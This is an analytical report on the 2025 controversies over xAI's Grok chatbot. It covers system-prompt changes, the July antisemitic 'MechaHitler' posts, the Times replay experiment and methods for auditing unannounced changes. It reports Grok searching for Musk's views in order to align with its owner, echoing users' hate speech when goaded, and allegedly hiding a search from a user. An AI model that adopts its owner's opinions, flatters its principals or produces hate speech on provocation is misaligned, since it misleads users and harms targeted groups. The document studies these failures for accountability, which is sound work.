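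After the May incident, xAI announced that it would publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In February Babuschkin had already written, in a post he later deleted, that xAI did not protect its prompts "because we believe users should be able to see" what it asks of Grok. At the time, though, the prompt included an instruction that Grok never display it, which he described as a precaution against Grok including the text in answers by accident.

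Publishing the instructions on GitHub was an improvement, because outsiders no longer had to extract them from Grok and wonder whether it had invented them. Few other big AI companies published theirs. But the archive was incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that xAI updated it by hand, and that its published history lacked a line the company blamed for the antisemitic posts of July 2025. Even a complete archive would leave out fine-tuning and search settings. If The Decoder was right in April that xAI had adjusted Grok without touching the prompt, the archive would not have shown the change.

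### July: Grok 4 searches for Musk's opinions

After Grok 4 was released on 9 July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering controversial questions. This time, nothing in the published instructions explained the behaviour. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes buying a subscription and reproducing it on his first attempt, when he asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and told it to answer in one word.

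Grok 4 displays a summary of its reasoning, so he could follow the steps. The summary included statements that Grok had no personal opinions but was built to seek truth, and that a search might help. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for posts from Musk's account containing the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Its stated reason for looking at his views was "to see if they guide the answer", and it then answered "Israel".

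Others found the same pattern on abortion, the First Amendment and immigration, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Grok did not search for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango, and it did not always do so on political questions. When one user asked Willison's question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

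Willison suspected a hidden instruction and looked for one. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which told it to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Neither the prompt nor the instructions for the search tool mentioned Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok often checked Musk's view when asked for an opinion because it could identify itself as Grok 4, built by xAI, and Musk as xAI's owner.

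A small change in wording produced some support for the guess. When he asked "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support", Grok ignored the one-word limit, ran three web searches and two X searches, and produced a long reply with a table of arguments for each side. The new question covered the same topic but was no longer about Grok. The comparison uses only one run of each wording, and Grok's answers vary between runs, so it is suggestive at most.

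On 15 July xAI confirmed the guess. It explained that when Grok 4 is asked "What do you think?", the model reasons that as an AI it has no opinion, but that it is Grok 4 by xAI, so it searches for what xAI or Musk has said in order "to align itself with the company". In the same statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI said that when users asked Grok for its surname, it searched the internet because it had none, and found a viral meme from the previous week in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

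Both failures follow the same steps. The question requires a fact about Grok that the model's weights don't supply, so the model searches for it and finds whatever people have posted about Grok or its owner. A person asked for an opinion they don't have might say so, but Grok's training evidently made it more likely to look for an answer, and it used the identity in its prompt to decide where to look.

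xAI's account leaves out an important step. Knowing who owns a company is not a reason to adopt his opinion on Gaza, and xAI didn't explain why the model treated it as one. Perhaps Grok picked up from ordinary text that employees speak for their employers. Perhaps tutors had preferred answers that agreed with the company, and post-training reinforced the habit. xAI's statement is compatible with either.

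The security researcher Marcus Hutchins reported that Grok tried to hide the search from him, and Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) described this as deliberate deception. But Willison's version showed the search. A system designed to pass off Musk's views as independent analysis would be unlikely to display the query. If xAI had trained Musk's positions into the weights instead, Grok would not have needed to search, and users would have seen only the answer.

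### The correction

In a developer's comment added to the prompt by 13 July, xAI acknowledged that answering from its creators' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later the company added a more direct instruction that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. When asked about its preferences, Grok was told to "provide your own reasoned perspective".

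Another change addressed Grok's answers about its surname. xAI instructed Grok to treat outside sources as untrustworthy on questions about its own identity or preferences, avoid searching, and "Trust your own knowledge and values". xAI later added the words "even when asked".

These lines are more precise than an order to be sceptical because they name the behaviour to avoid. But with Musk's posts and Grok's own press coverage excluded, Grok has to draw its opinions from its other sources and its weights, which had produced answers somewhat left of centre in political tests of earlier versions. In effect, xAI was telling Grok to have the values that Musk had complained about for two years. The company also seems to have understood that the prompt was a temporary fix, since it promised to repair the model.

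### November: praise for the owner

On 20 November 2025, users of X were sharing answers in which Grok praised Musk extravagantly. In one, it rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. In February, Grok had named him the biggest spreader of disinformation on X.

Musk responded that day that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into the praise. The term means wording a request to make a model produce something its makers don't want. Walls did this in February when he encouraged Grok to swear at Musk, and a user could as easily lead it towards flattery, then share a screenshot that leaves out the earlier part of the conversation. But a plain request to compare Musk with an athlete is not adversarial, and a sound model should answer it correctly.

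The July correction may not have covered a ranking of Musk against LeBron James, because it told Grok not to adopt Musk's stated beliefs and the ranking is a belief about Musk. A model that bases its views on its owner's might also protect his reputation without being told to. Post-training that rewarded favourable answers about him, or a new line in the prompt, could have the same effect.

A tester could distinguish Musk's explanation from these alternatives by asking Grok to make the same neutrally worded comparisons many times, some about Musk and some about other billionaires. If Grok flattered all of them, the cause would be a general tendency to flatter, but if it flattered only Musk, adversarial prompting would not explain it.

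## The July 2025 update and the antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 the Grok bot praised Adolf Hitler in public replies on X, and xAI switched it off the same day. The company later blamed a software error that had brought back old instructions, while many critics blamed the new political instructions xAI had published two days earlier. The model probably had both sets of instructions when it wrote the posts, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

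### From the June complaint to the new prompt

In mid-June Grok told an X user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), this is correct, and the pattern goes back to at least 2001. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it.

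On 21 June, Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training Grok. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, showed that the replies included numerous falsehoods, such as claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. According to NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*, when people tested it, some answers sounded more like right-wing figures and left out nuance about minorities and discrimination that earlier answers had included, while others still undermined Musk.

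xAI published new instructions for Grok at 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. One line told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another said its answers should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. The Verge noted that xAI might also have made changes it had not published. If Musk's announcement on Friday was accurate, it must have done, because these lines appeared two days later.

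Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs people about AI's abilities and dangers, told Fortune that the change came on Monday 7 July. Both dates could be right, because xAI updates its public archive by hand and the bot may have received a line before or after it appeared there.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that Hansen thought the July instructions were more aggressive than the May ones. The May prompt had told Grok not to defer blindly to the media, which left it free to judge each report, whereas the July prompt told it to assume media bias from the start. Hansen also said that Grok had always been further right than other chatbots, but this does not match the results of political tests on its earlier versions.

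By Tuesday morning users were sharing an answer in which Grok said that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental". Grok cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and mentioned "needed reforms like Project 2025", the foundation's programme for a conservative government. The answer was openly partisan, but many American conservatives would have agreed with it.

### The posts of 8 July

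The best-known posts that day grew out of a thread about floods that had killed children at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Czopek, citing Rolling Stone, wrote that a troll account with a Jewish-sounding surname had called the children "future fascists". Grok drew attention to the surname and added a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme. When users asked what the catchphrase meant, Grok replied with stereotypes about Jews.

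Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, celebrated the replies. Under his post, a user asked which twentieth-century figure was best suited to deal with the supposed problem, and Grok named Hitler. When asked why, it described the methods of the Holocaust with approval. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein.

NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and that other users got it to write violent rape narratives.

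xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 pm Pacific time, or 6:13 pm in the east. At around six, Grok had blamed its earlier posts on "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism. An hour later the account announced that xAI was removing the posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That suggests a filter between the model and the public. Late that evening the company also removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt, according to a copy of Ars Technica's *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*.

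Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". The same day he introduced Grok 4, a release xAI had planned before the incident.

### xAI's explanation

The apology came out around midnight on Friday 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) dates it to late Friday, and Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* dates it to early Saturday. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces the technical part in full.

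xAI said that at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July it had updated an "upstream code path", meaning a part of the software that prepares the text before the model reads it. The update made the program append a set of instructions that xAI had stopped using. They stayed there for 16 hours, which agrees with the 3:13 pm shutdown.

The restored text told Grok that it was a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" and extremely sceptical of mainstream authority and the media. It also told Grok to mention any news or backstory related to a post, avoid obvious reactions and leave out links and citations. The instruction published on 6 July allowed politically incorrect claims only if Grok could substantiate them, but without links or citations users would have had no sources to check.

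xAI said it had found the cause through ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault disappears. It named three lines:

- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of the post and "Reflect that in your response".
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already said.

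According to xAI, these lines made the bot prioritize engaging the user over its "core values" and reinforce any leanings already in the thread, including hate speech.

A bot that copies a thread's tone and tries to be entertaining will tease a referee if it is replying to football fans who are teasing him. Under Torba's post, the same instructions call for something his followers will enjoy. The bot's own replies may also have made the problem worse. If the program included them when it passed a thread to the model, one hateful answer would have helped set the tone for the next.

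The phrase "maximally based" got much of the attention, and Blaze Media's *Grok issues a formal apology* put it in the headline, but xAI did not list it among the lines at fault. xAI did not list the instruction to be sceptical either. That makes sense, because the instruction was already in the bot's published prompt in May, when Grok cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll but did not recommend Hitler.

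xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" and that no other service using its models was affected. The incident would then be a failure of software and instructions, with the weights unchanged.

### How well the explanation holds up

The timing supports xAI's account. The published lines had been in the archive since Sunday evening, and Hansen believed they were in use on Monday. The praise for Hitler that reporters documented came on Tuesday, within hours of the faulty update. An instruction added overnight fits that timing better than one that had been in place for a day or more.

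The comparison is flawed, though, because the flood thread also became famous on Tuesday, and people who saw the screenshots came to provoke the bot. More users were asking for hateful answers than on Monday, so some increase would have been likely even with the same instructions.

Readers can't confirm xAI's account from the public archive, because the archive's history doesn't include the line about people who are politically correct. xAI either dropped the line before it began publishing prompts in May or used it later without publishing it. Either way, someone checking the archive on the night of 7 July would not have seen the instructions that xAI later blamed.

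xAI's explanation also leaves out the lines published on 6 July. The faulty code appended the old text to whatever the bot was already receiving, so the model probably read both sets. Each told it not to worry about offending polite opinion. The three lines xAI identified might have done little harm without the newer ones. An ablation reveals the effect only of the lines that the engineers remove, and xAI didn't say whether it had tried the restored instructions without those of 6 July. Nor did it publish the results, or say whether any of the three lines could cause the problem alone.

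Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, a senior fellow at the pro-immigrant nonprofit American Immigration Council, suggested that the published line might have turned Grok into "Nazi 4Chan", a reference to the anonymous message board. Read literally, though, the line requires claims to be well substantiated, and no evidence could substantiate praise for Hitler.

However, a language model doesn't necessarily read instructions that literally. It learns what usually accompanies a phrase, and people who announce online that they are being politically incorrect often go on to say something bigoted. 4chan's notorious politics board is named "Politically Incorrect". The phrase could have led the model to talk that way despite the condition attached to it. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, made a similar point to Czopek, comparing the instruction to turning up a dial. On its own, this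 explanation doesn't easily explain why the worst posts came a day or more after the line was published.

**Users who provoked the bot.** Musk's explanation covers some of the posts, particularly those that neo-Nazi accounts requested, but not all of them. Engadget noted that Grok made some Nazi references unprompted. In the flood thread, Grok had already commented on the surname before Torba's followers asked it about Hitler. The troll's post was cruel and probably meant to provoke, but the remark Czopek quoted from it did not mention Jews.

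The historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok and called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", according to a TechCrunch extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. His objection is stronger against Musk than against xAI. An instruction to avoid obvious reactions, supply backstory and offend people could produce a hateful reply in a thread where nobody else had written one. But xAI emphasised that the bot echoed other people's posts, which doesn't account for unprompted remarks.

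Musk and xAI also gave different explanations of what failed. Musk described Grok as "too eager to please", which is a fault acquired in training. Three days later, xAI said the cause was independent of the model. Both explanations could be partly right if Grok was already unusually willing to go along with users and the restored instructions told it to go even further.

None of the instructions xAI released mentions Jews, surnames or Hitler, so Grok must have picked up the meme from its training text or from posts it read that day. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he wasn't surprised by the toxic answers, because developers first train such models on unfiltered online data. Mahadevan noted that Grok's training material includes X posts.

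Other companies' models learn from much of the same internet text and can presumably recognise an antisemitic meme too, but their later training teaches them not to volunteer it. The relevant question is how easily an instruction could undo such training in Grok, and xAI's account implies that three sentences were enough. Users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler within a day of its release in 2016, so the problem is older than Grok, though developers have had years to learn from it.

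"Independent of the underlying language model" is true only in a narrow sense. No change to the weights seems to have set off the incident, but the instructions could only bring out what Grok had already learned to produce. xAI could have tested the role of training by running the same threads and instructions through another company's model. If that model had refused, much of the blame would belong to Grok's training.

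The restored instructions probably turned a bot that had recently become more partisan into one that would repeat and invent hate speech, and the provocations then produced some of the worst examples. How much the 6 July lines contributed is unclear, because xAI hasn't published the comparison that would show it.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called xAI's account a flimsy excuse and argued that the incident was rooted in Musk's efforts to build his own politics into Grok, which would otherwise often contradict him. This criticism concerns why xAI wrote such instructions, so it could be right even if every technical detail in the apology is accurate. A programming error may have restored the old text, but someone at xAI had once written it for the bot to follow.

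### The rewritten prompt and the line's return

xAI rewrote the prompt on 11 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The new version told Grok to be more independent and "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect claims. When the New York Times later tested the old prompts, it found that the rewrite had moved Grok's answers further right on more than half of its questions. xAI was apologising for one set of political instructions while strengthening another.

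The exact date when xAI restored the line is uncertain. Field wrote on 15 July, in *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, that xAI had put it back "in recent days". A copy of Grok 4's prompt dated 13 July, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), already contains it.

The likely reason is that the bot and the chat assistant have separate prompts, both of which xAI keeps in its archive. The Decoder reported that xAI had removed the permission from Grok 3 after the posts, but that Grok 4's prompt still included it. So the permission probably returned to the bot's prompt on 15 July, and xAI never removed it from all of its products.

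The wording had also changed by the time The Decoder quoted the prompt after the apology. Grok now had to support politically incorrect claims with "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". Another new line let it ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question. Grok had been copying the tone of X users on 8 July, and the prompt now told it to assume that they were biased, as well as the media.

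The sequence gives four periods to compare:

| Period | "Politically incorrect" line in the bot's prompt | Old instructions restored | What the bot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 7 July to late on 7 July | yes | no | answers moved right |
| Late on 7 July to the shutdown on 8 July | yes | yes | antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler |
| 11 to 14 July | no, as far as the reports show | no | resumed posting and disowned "MechaHitler" |
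| From 15 July | yes | no | no second outbreak on the scale of 8 July |

The bot was back on X by the weekend of the apology. Engadget reported that when users complained xAI had lobotomised it, Grok replied that the company had "fixed a bug". That same weekend, the $300-a-month Grok 4 Heavy answered "Hitler" when users asked for its surname. xAI traced this to web search, and it happened in a different product, so it doesn't show that the bot on X had returned to its earlier behaviour.

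The last row of the table shows that the "politically incorrect" line was not enough to cause another outbreak under the conditions of late July. The line may still have contributed to the outbreak on 8 July, when the bot was also reading the old instructions.

Other conditions had also changed. Czopek reported that Grok 4 had replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, so the bot may have been running on different weights. xAI had added tests and monitoring. If it was also filtering replies for hate speech before they appeared, as its 8 July announcement suggested, the model could have kept writing such answers without the public seeing them. xAI also introduced its instruction about independent analysis on the day the line returned.

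The first two periods make a better comparison, because they were only hours apart and Grok probably ran on the same model with the same published lines in both. The comparison favours xAI's claim that the restored instructions mattered most. But the first period was short, and far fewer people were trying to make the bot praise Hitler then.

### Official reactions

Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, according to Reuters reporting cited by NPR. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". The League had defended Musk earlier in the year when many other Jewish groups had not.

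Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, announced her resignation the morning after the posts but did not say whether they were the reason. A planned partnership between xAI and the U.S. federal government fell apart after the "MechaHitler" replies, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*.

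## Re-running Grok with its old system prompts

The public incidents of 2025 make poor experiments because, from one day to the next, users asked different questions, the news changed, and xAI sometimes changed the model along with its instructions. Four New York Times journalists, Stuart Thompson, Teresa Mondría Terol, Kate Conger and Dylan Freedman, removed most of these differences in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, published on 2 September 2025. They ran Grok with system prompts that xAI had used since May, one at a time, and asked the same political questions under each.

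### How the replay worked

The reporters used 41 questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs opinion surveys. According to The Decoder, they sent the questions through xAI's API. There they could ask all 41 under xAI's system prompt of 16 May, then again under the prompt of 6 July. If the model behind the API is the same both times, any consistent difference between the answers must come from the prompt.

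The difference has to hold across repeated runs because a language model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reported a total of thousands of responses. Accounts of the analysis mention five dated prompts and a run with none. Asking 41 questions once under each of these six conditions would yield only 246 answers, so the reporters probably asked each question several times per prompt.

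Neither eWeek nor The Decoder names the model version, gives the exact number of repeats, or explains how the reporters decided that one answer was to the right of another. The last omission matters most because the reporters could have made Grok choose from the survey's fixed options, or let it write freely and graded the text. Röttger and colleagues had found that those methods can give different results.

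### What had moved by 11 July

By the prompt of 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government or the economy. On about a third, most of them about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, they had moved left. These shares translate into rough counts:

| Direction | Share of questions | Rough count out of 41 | Main subjects |
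|---|---|---|---|
| Right | more than half | at least 21 | government, the economy |
| Left | about a third | about 14 | abortion, discrimination |
| No clear move | the rest | 6 at most | not reported |

Some accounts describe the second row differently. The Decoder wrote that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, and eWeek that its social answers "often stay to the left". Either would mean that the prompts had not moved those answers. But FlowingData quotes the Times passage, according to which the answers to about a third of the questions moved to the left. The German technology site heise also reported, in *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, that the social answers had become more left-wing and that the gap between subjects had grown. eWeek is the least careful of these sources, since it blames the July praise for Hitler on a rogue employee,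 which was roughly xAI's explanation for the South Africa replies in May.

The prompts moved Grok's social answers in the opposite direction from the one Musk wanted. One possible reason is that xAI's instructions never named a political side. They told Grok to distrust the media, think independently and not worry about giving offence. A writer who distrusts authority may well want lower taxes and fewer regulations, and may also want the state to stay out of decisions about abortion. The same instructions would then move Grok right on the economy and left on abortion. This explains the answers on discrimination less well, because someone who distrusts authority would usually oppose laws that tell employers whom to hire.

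The counts are also less lopsided than "more than half" suggests. If 35 questions moved and each was equally likely to go either way, at least 21 would move to the right about one time in six. The clear division by subject is better evidence than the total, because chance alone would be unlikely to separate economic questions from social ones.

The counts also don't measure how far the answers moved. At most six answers stayed the same in the reporters' counts, so the reporters may have included quite small changes, which can come from randomness. They could have checked by running one prompt twice and counting how many answers seemed to shift. None of the reports mentions such a check.

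According to heise, Grok's answers had become increasingly conservative since May, with one exception. The first update after the antisemitic posts of 8 July pushed them sharply left, and xAI reversed that within days. heise doesn't say which edit this was, but it was probably the removal of the line that allowed politically incorrect claims.

*Who Controls the Conversation* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces several of these edits from xAI's archive for "Ask Grok", evidently the bot on X. The archive dates the deletion to 9 July. On 12 July, xAI added that a response "can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated", and that Grok was "not afraid to make fair and rational criticisms". On 15 July, it removed a passage that gave Grok a dry sense of humour and allowed vulgarity.

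The 12 July edit may well be the version that the Times dated 11 July, since the dates in the archive and the newspaper could easily differ by a day. If so, the rightward jump has at least two possible causes: the new instruction about mainstream media, which The Decoder emphasised, and the permission that xAI had also restored. The reporters replayed whole prompts, so their results can't separate the effects of these two changes. To do that, a tester would have to delete one line at a time and ask the 41 questions again.

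According to the archive, the permission apparently returned in reworded form on 12 July, not on 15 July as The Decoder reported. The bot was therefore posting with that permission for most of the quiet days after the outbreak, which is another reason to doubt that the line alone caused the outbreak.

### Three questions

Averages don't show how the answers themselves changed, but the accounts of the analysis describe Grok's responses to three questions in enough detail to compare them.

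The first question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok said it could not give a verdict "without neutral statistics". In June, the live bot had given the answer about right-wing violence that Musk promised to change. Under the 6 July prompt, Grok answered that "data and analysis suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

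This counts as a move to the right, and it also made Grok less accurate, because the June answer was correct. Grok seems to have met the prompt's demand for substantiated claims by mentioning data without naming a source, at least in the sentence The Decoder quoted.

Asked how many genders there are, Grok said "potentially infinite" with the 8 July prompt, but with the 11 July prompt it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that, scientifically, there are two. This shift to the right on a social question went against the general pattern. Comparing these two prompts probably also exaggerates the net change since May, because the 8 July prompt seems to be the one that pushed Grok's answers left.

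In the third example, an X user asked the live bot what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called this an "idiotic response", eWeek reported. He said he would "fix that by morning", in the wording of WBUR (2025), a Boston radio station that interviewed Conger. By the next morning Grok's answer was low fertility rates, a subject Musk raises often.

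The timing makes this the most striking of the three, but the evidence is weaker than for the replayed prompts. Both answers came from the public bot, which could search and read posts. By morning, those posts would have included Musk's complaint and people's replies to it, and Grok 4 had already sometimes looked up its owner's views. A prompt edit is still the more likely cause, since Musk had promised a fix. But an edit is unlikely to have led Grok to fertility without mentioning it, and the published lines quoted in these reports don't mention it.

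Musk could evidently change overnight Grok's answer to a question he cared about, but getting all its answers to agree with him was harder. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control", and pointed out that it still criticised Musk and his positions every day.

### Grok without a system prompt

The reporters also asked unprompted Grok the questions. The Decoder reported that this version's answers were much more neutral than the public Grok's and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

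The replays show that different prompts produce different answers, but not whether the weights already leaned right. As a control, the reporters ran Grok without the prompt, and most of the difference between it and its competitors disappeared. So in the summer of 2025, Grok's distinctive politics came mainly from the system prompt. Either xAI had not tried to train Musk's politics into the weights, or its attempts had not yet had much effect.

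"Neutral" here means close to rival models, which most tests had placed left of centre. Unprompted Grok resembled those models, as one would expect if xAI had trained it on similar text and ratings. A conservative could reasonably conclude from this that xAI's prompts were correcting a slant, at least on the economic questions, but that argument is harder to make for the result on political violence.

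The Decoder concluded that the public Grok's slant was "the result of deliberate editorial choices" for a particular audience. The experiment supports the claim that the system prompt contributed to the slant, but it can't show that xAI intended each shift. The company presumably did not intend to make Grok more progressive on abortion, for example. Running xAI's prompts on ChatGPT or Gemini would show how much of the change was specific to Grok.

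### What the replay leaves out

The replay left out the X posts and search results that the live bot reads. When asked about political violence, Grok said in the replay that it lacked the statistics to answer. In June, the live bot gave an answer that the research supports, quite possibly because it had looked it up. The comparison is imperfect because xAI may have edited the prompt in between, but it suggests that the replay can underestimate what the live bot knew.

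On 8 July the difference was much greater. Given the prompt with that date, Grok described infinite genders, while the bot on X was praising Hitler. This is probably largely because the prompt is the version xAI published that evening, after removing the permission. But replaying the prompt published that morning would not have reproduced the bot's behavior either, because the archive lacks a line that xAI blamed for the posts.

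Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, in the middle of the series of prompts, so no single model matches all of them. Using one model throughout is the right way to isolate the effect of the prompt, but some of the answers will be ones that no user could have received at the time.

Later versions of Grok also have new weights. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 answer questions about abortion differently. Developers can no longer query Grok 3, so anyone who repeated the Times's experiment now with the May 2025 prompt would be measuring how a newer model responds to an old instruction.

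That autumn, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina showed how far the API and the public product can differ. For *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), they asked models from four companies to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim from 0 to 100. The claim paraphrased the ideas of Frank Salter, an author popular on the far right who presents immigration as a loss of "ethnic genetic interests". Every model gave sensible scores to two control statements, one well established and one long refuted.

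At the end of October 2025, Grok 4 on the web scored the claim anywhere from 10 to 92, averaging 33. Two weeks later Grok scored it 70 to 75 almost every time, averaging 71. The API's average stayed at about 25 throughout, so tests run only through the API would have missed the shift. xAI announced no change, though on 7 November Musk had reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts.

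This could be a second case of the prompt changing the answers while the weights stayed the same, but the website may instead have started sending users to a Fast model, with different weights, in early November. Later that month Scarso and colleagues tested Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, through the API, and it scored exactly 70. Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 75, while the older Grok 3 and Grok 4 scored 30 and 24, and other companies' models scored between 15 and 45. Scarso and colleagues list such rerouting among the things that outsiders can't see.

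Whichever explanation is right for the website, the API scores show that the Times's conclusion may no longer have held by November 2025. With no consumer prompt in place, some Grok models rated a far-right claim about genetics and migration two to five times as credible as most competitors did. A high rating for one claim doesn't establish a general political slant, but it means that nobody can assume the slant was still only in the prompt.

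The public product also changed. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 75 through the API, but 13 of 15 runs on the website returned only a 0. Scarso and colleagues interpreted the zeros as a malfunction, since one run gave 40 and then added 0 as a second answer.

### A statistical test for unannounced changes

*Don't Change My View*, a 2025 paper by Paul Kröger and Emilio Barkett of Columbia University, proposes a way to detect when a provider has changed how its chatbot answers questions on a sensitive subject. The method needs only the chatbot's answers, whereas the Times needed xAI's old prompts to run its replay. It adapts a technique for finding out whether someone has copied a company's secret system prompt.

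The tester asks a handful of open questions several times each to get a baseline, and later asks the same questions the same number of times. A separate program, an embedding model, converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester averages the lists from each batch and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages. A value of 1 means that the averages point in the same direction, and lower values mean that the batches differ more.

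Even two batches of answers from an unchanged chatbot will differ a little. To measure how much, the tester pools the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two new batches, and computes the similarity again, repeating this many times. The tester shuffles only answers to the same question, because answers about prayer in schools would always differ from answers about pandemics. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a similarity at or below the real one. If the real similarity is 0.91 and only 4 of 1,000 shuffles fall that low, p is 0.004. Kröger and Barkett report a change whenever p is below 0.05.

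They tried it first on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4, with short prompts they had slanted themselves. Some prompts made the model an adherent of a religion or worldview. Others made it sympathetic to a conspiracy theory and told it not to say so. The test questions covered ordinary politics. For each model and type of slant, they ran 100 comparisons, including some controls in which the prompt had not changed. The test caught 73 to 76 of 77 changes of religion or worldview, depending on the model. It missed one conspiracy change on Claude and none on the other models. It never raised more than one false alarm in a set of 100.

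As a realistic case, they used the long Grok 4 prompt that xAI had published. GPT-4o wrote five questions, including one about religious symbols in courts. Their altered version of the prompt told Grok to favour "traditional values, individual liberty, and moral principles grounded in Judeo-Christian ethics", and to check media reports against "biblical values". The test detected the change in all 37 comparisons and gave no false positives in 13 controls.

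The test was easier than 37 out of 37 suggests, because Kröger and Barkett wrote only one altered prompt, a heavy-handed one, and compared it with the original repeatedly. xAI never published the May instruction about South Africa, so they could not test the method on a political edit that had caused an incident. The prompt they call neutral already told Grok to assume media bias and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. They therefore measured what a Christian conservative instruction adds to xAI's own political instructions, and did not measure the effect of xAI's instructions themselves.

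The test also doesn't show which way the answers moved. It would detect an edit that pushed Grok left as surely as one that pushed it right, and it might also detect an edit with no political content. The original technique's designers found that even spelling mistakes in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference. Kröger and Barkett suggest that when the test detects a change, it should be followed by a test of political positions, which is roughly what the Times did with its 41 questions.

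At a threshold of 0.05, an auditor who ran the test every day on a chatbot that never changed should expect about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold would reduce them, but the test would miss more of the subtle edits. The auditor would also need a baseline collected before the change, and in May 2025 few people had any reason to keep a daily record of what Grok said about South Africa.

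## What is known of how xAI trained Grok

Without its system prompt, Grok answered political questions in the summer of 2025 much as its competitors did, although xAI was founded to be different. Explaining this requires knowing how xAI trained the model, and outsiders can't re-run that training the way they re-ran xAI's prompts. They have to rely on company statements, Musk's testimony in court and press reports, some of them second-hand. The closest thing to a leaked document is a press account of the instructions xAI gave its tutors.

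### Musk's complaint about the training text

On 12 July 2025, four days after the Grok bot praised Hitler, Musk posted that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a woke Grok and "mechahitler". He wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative), meaning the large model underneath the product. He promised that the next foundation model, which he called V7, would be much better.

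The next day he described the garbage, writing that the internet held "a vast mountain of left-wing bullshit", a much smaller mountain from the right, and not much in the middle. He explained that "The right doesn't write very much!"

These are company statements, and Musk had an interest in blaming the internet for a model his company had built. But they are also an admission that he could not get what he wanted by editing the prompt. The Times's replays partly support this, since the prompt xAI wrote at about that time moved some answers left and others right.

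Musk's diagnosis of bad training text is open to doubt. In its apology, published within a day of his post, xAI blamed restored instructions for the antisemitic replies, and Musk himself had blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer. Bad instructions can be fixed by deleting a few lines, but fixing bad training text means building a new model.

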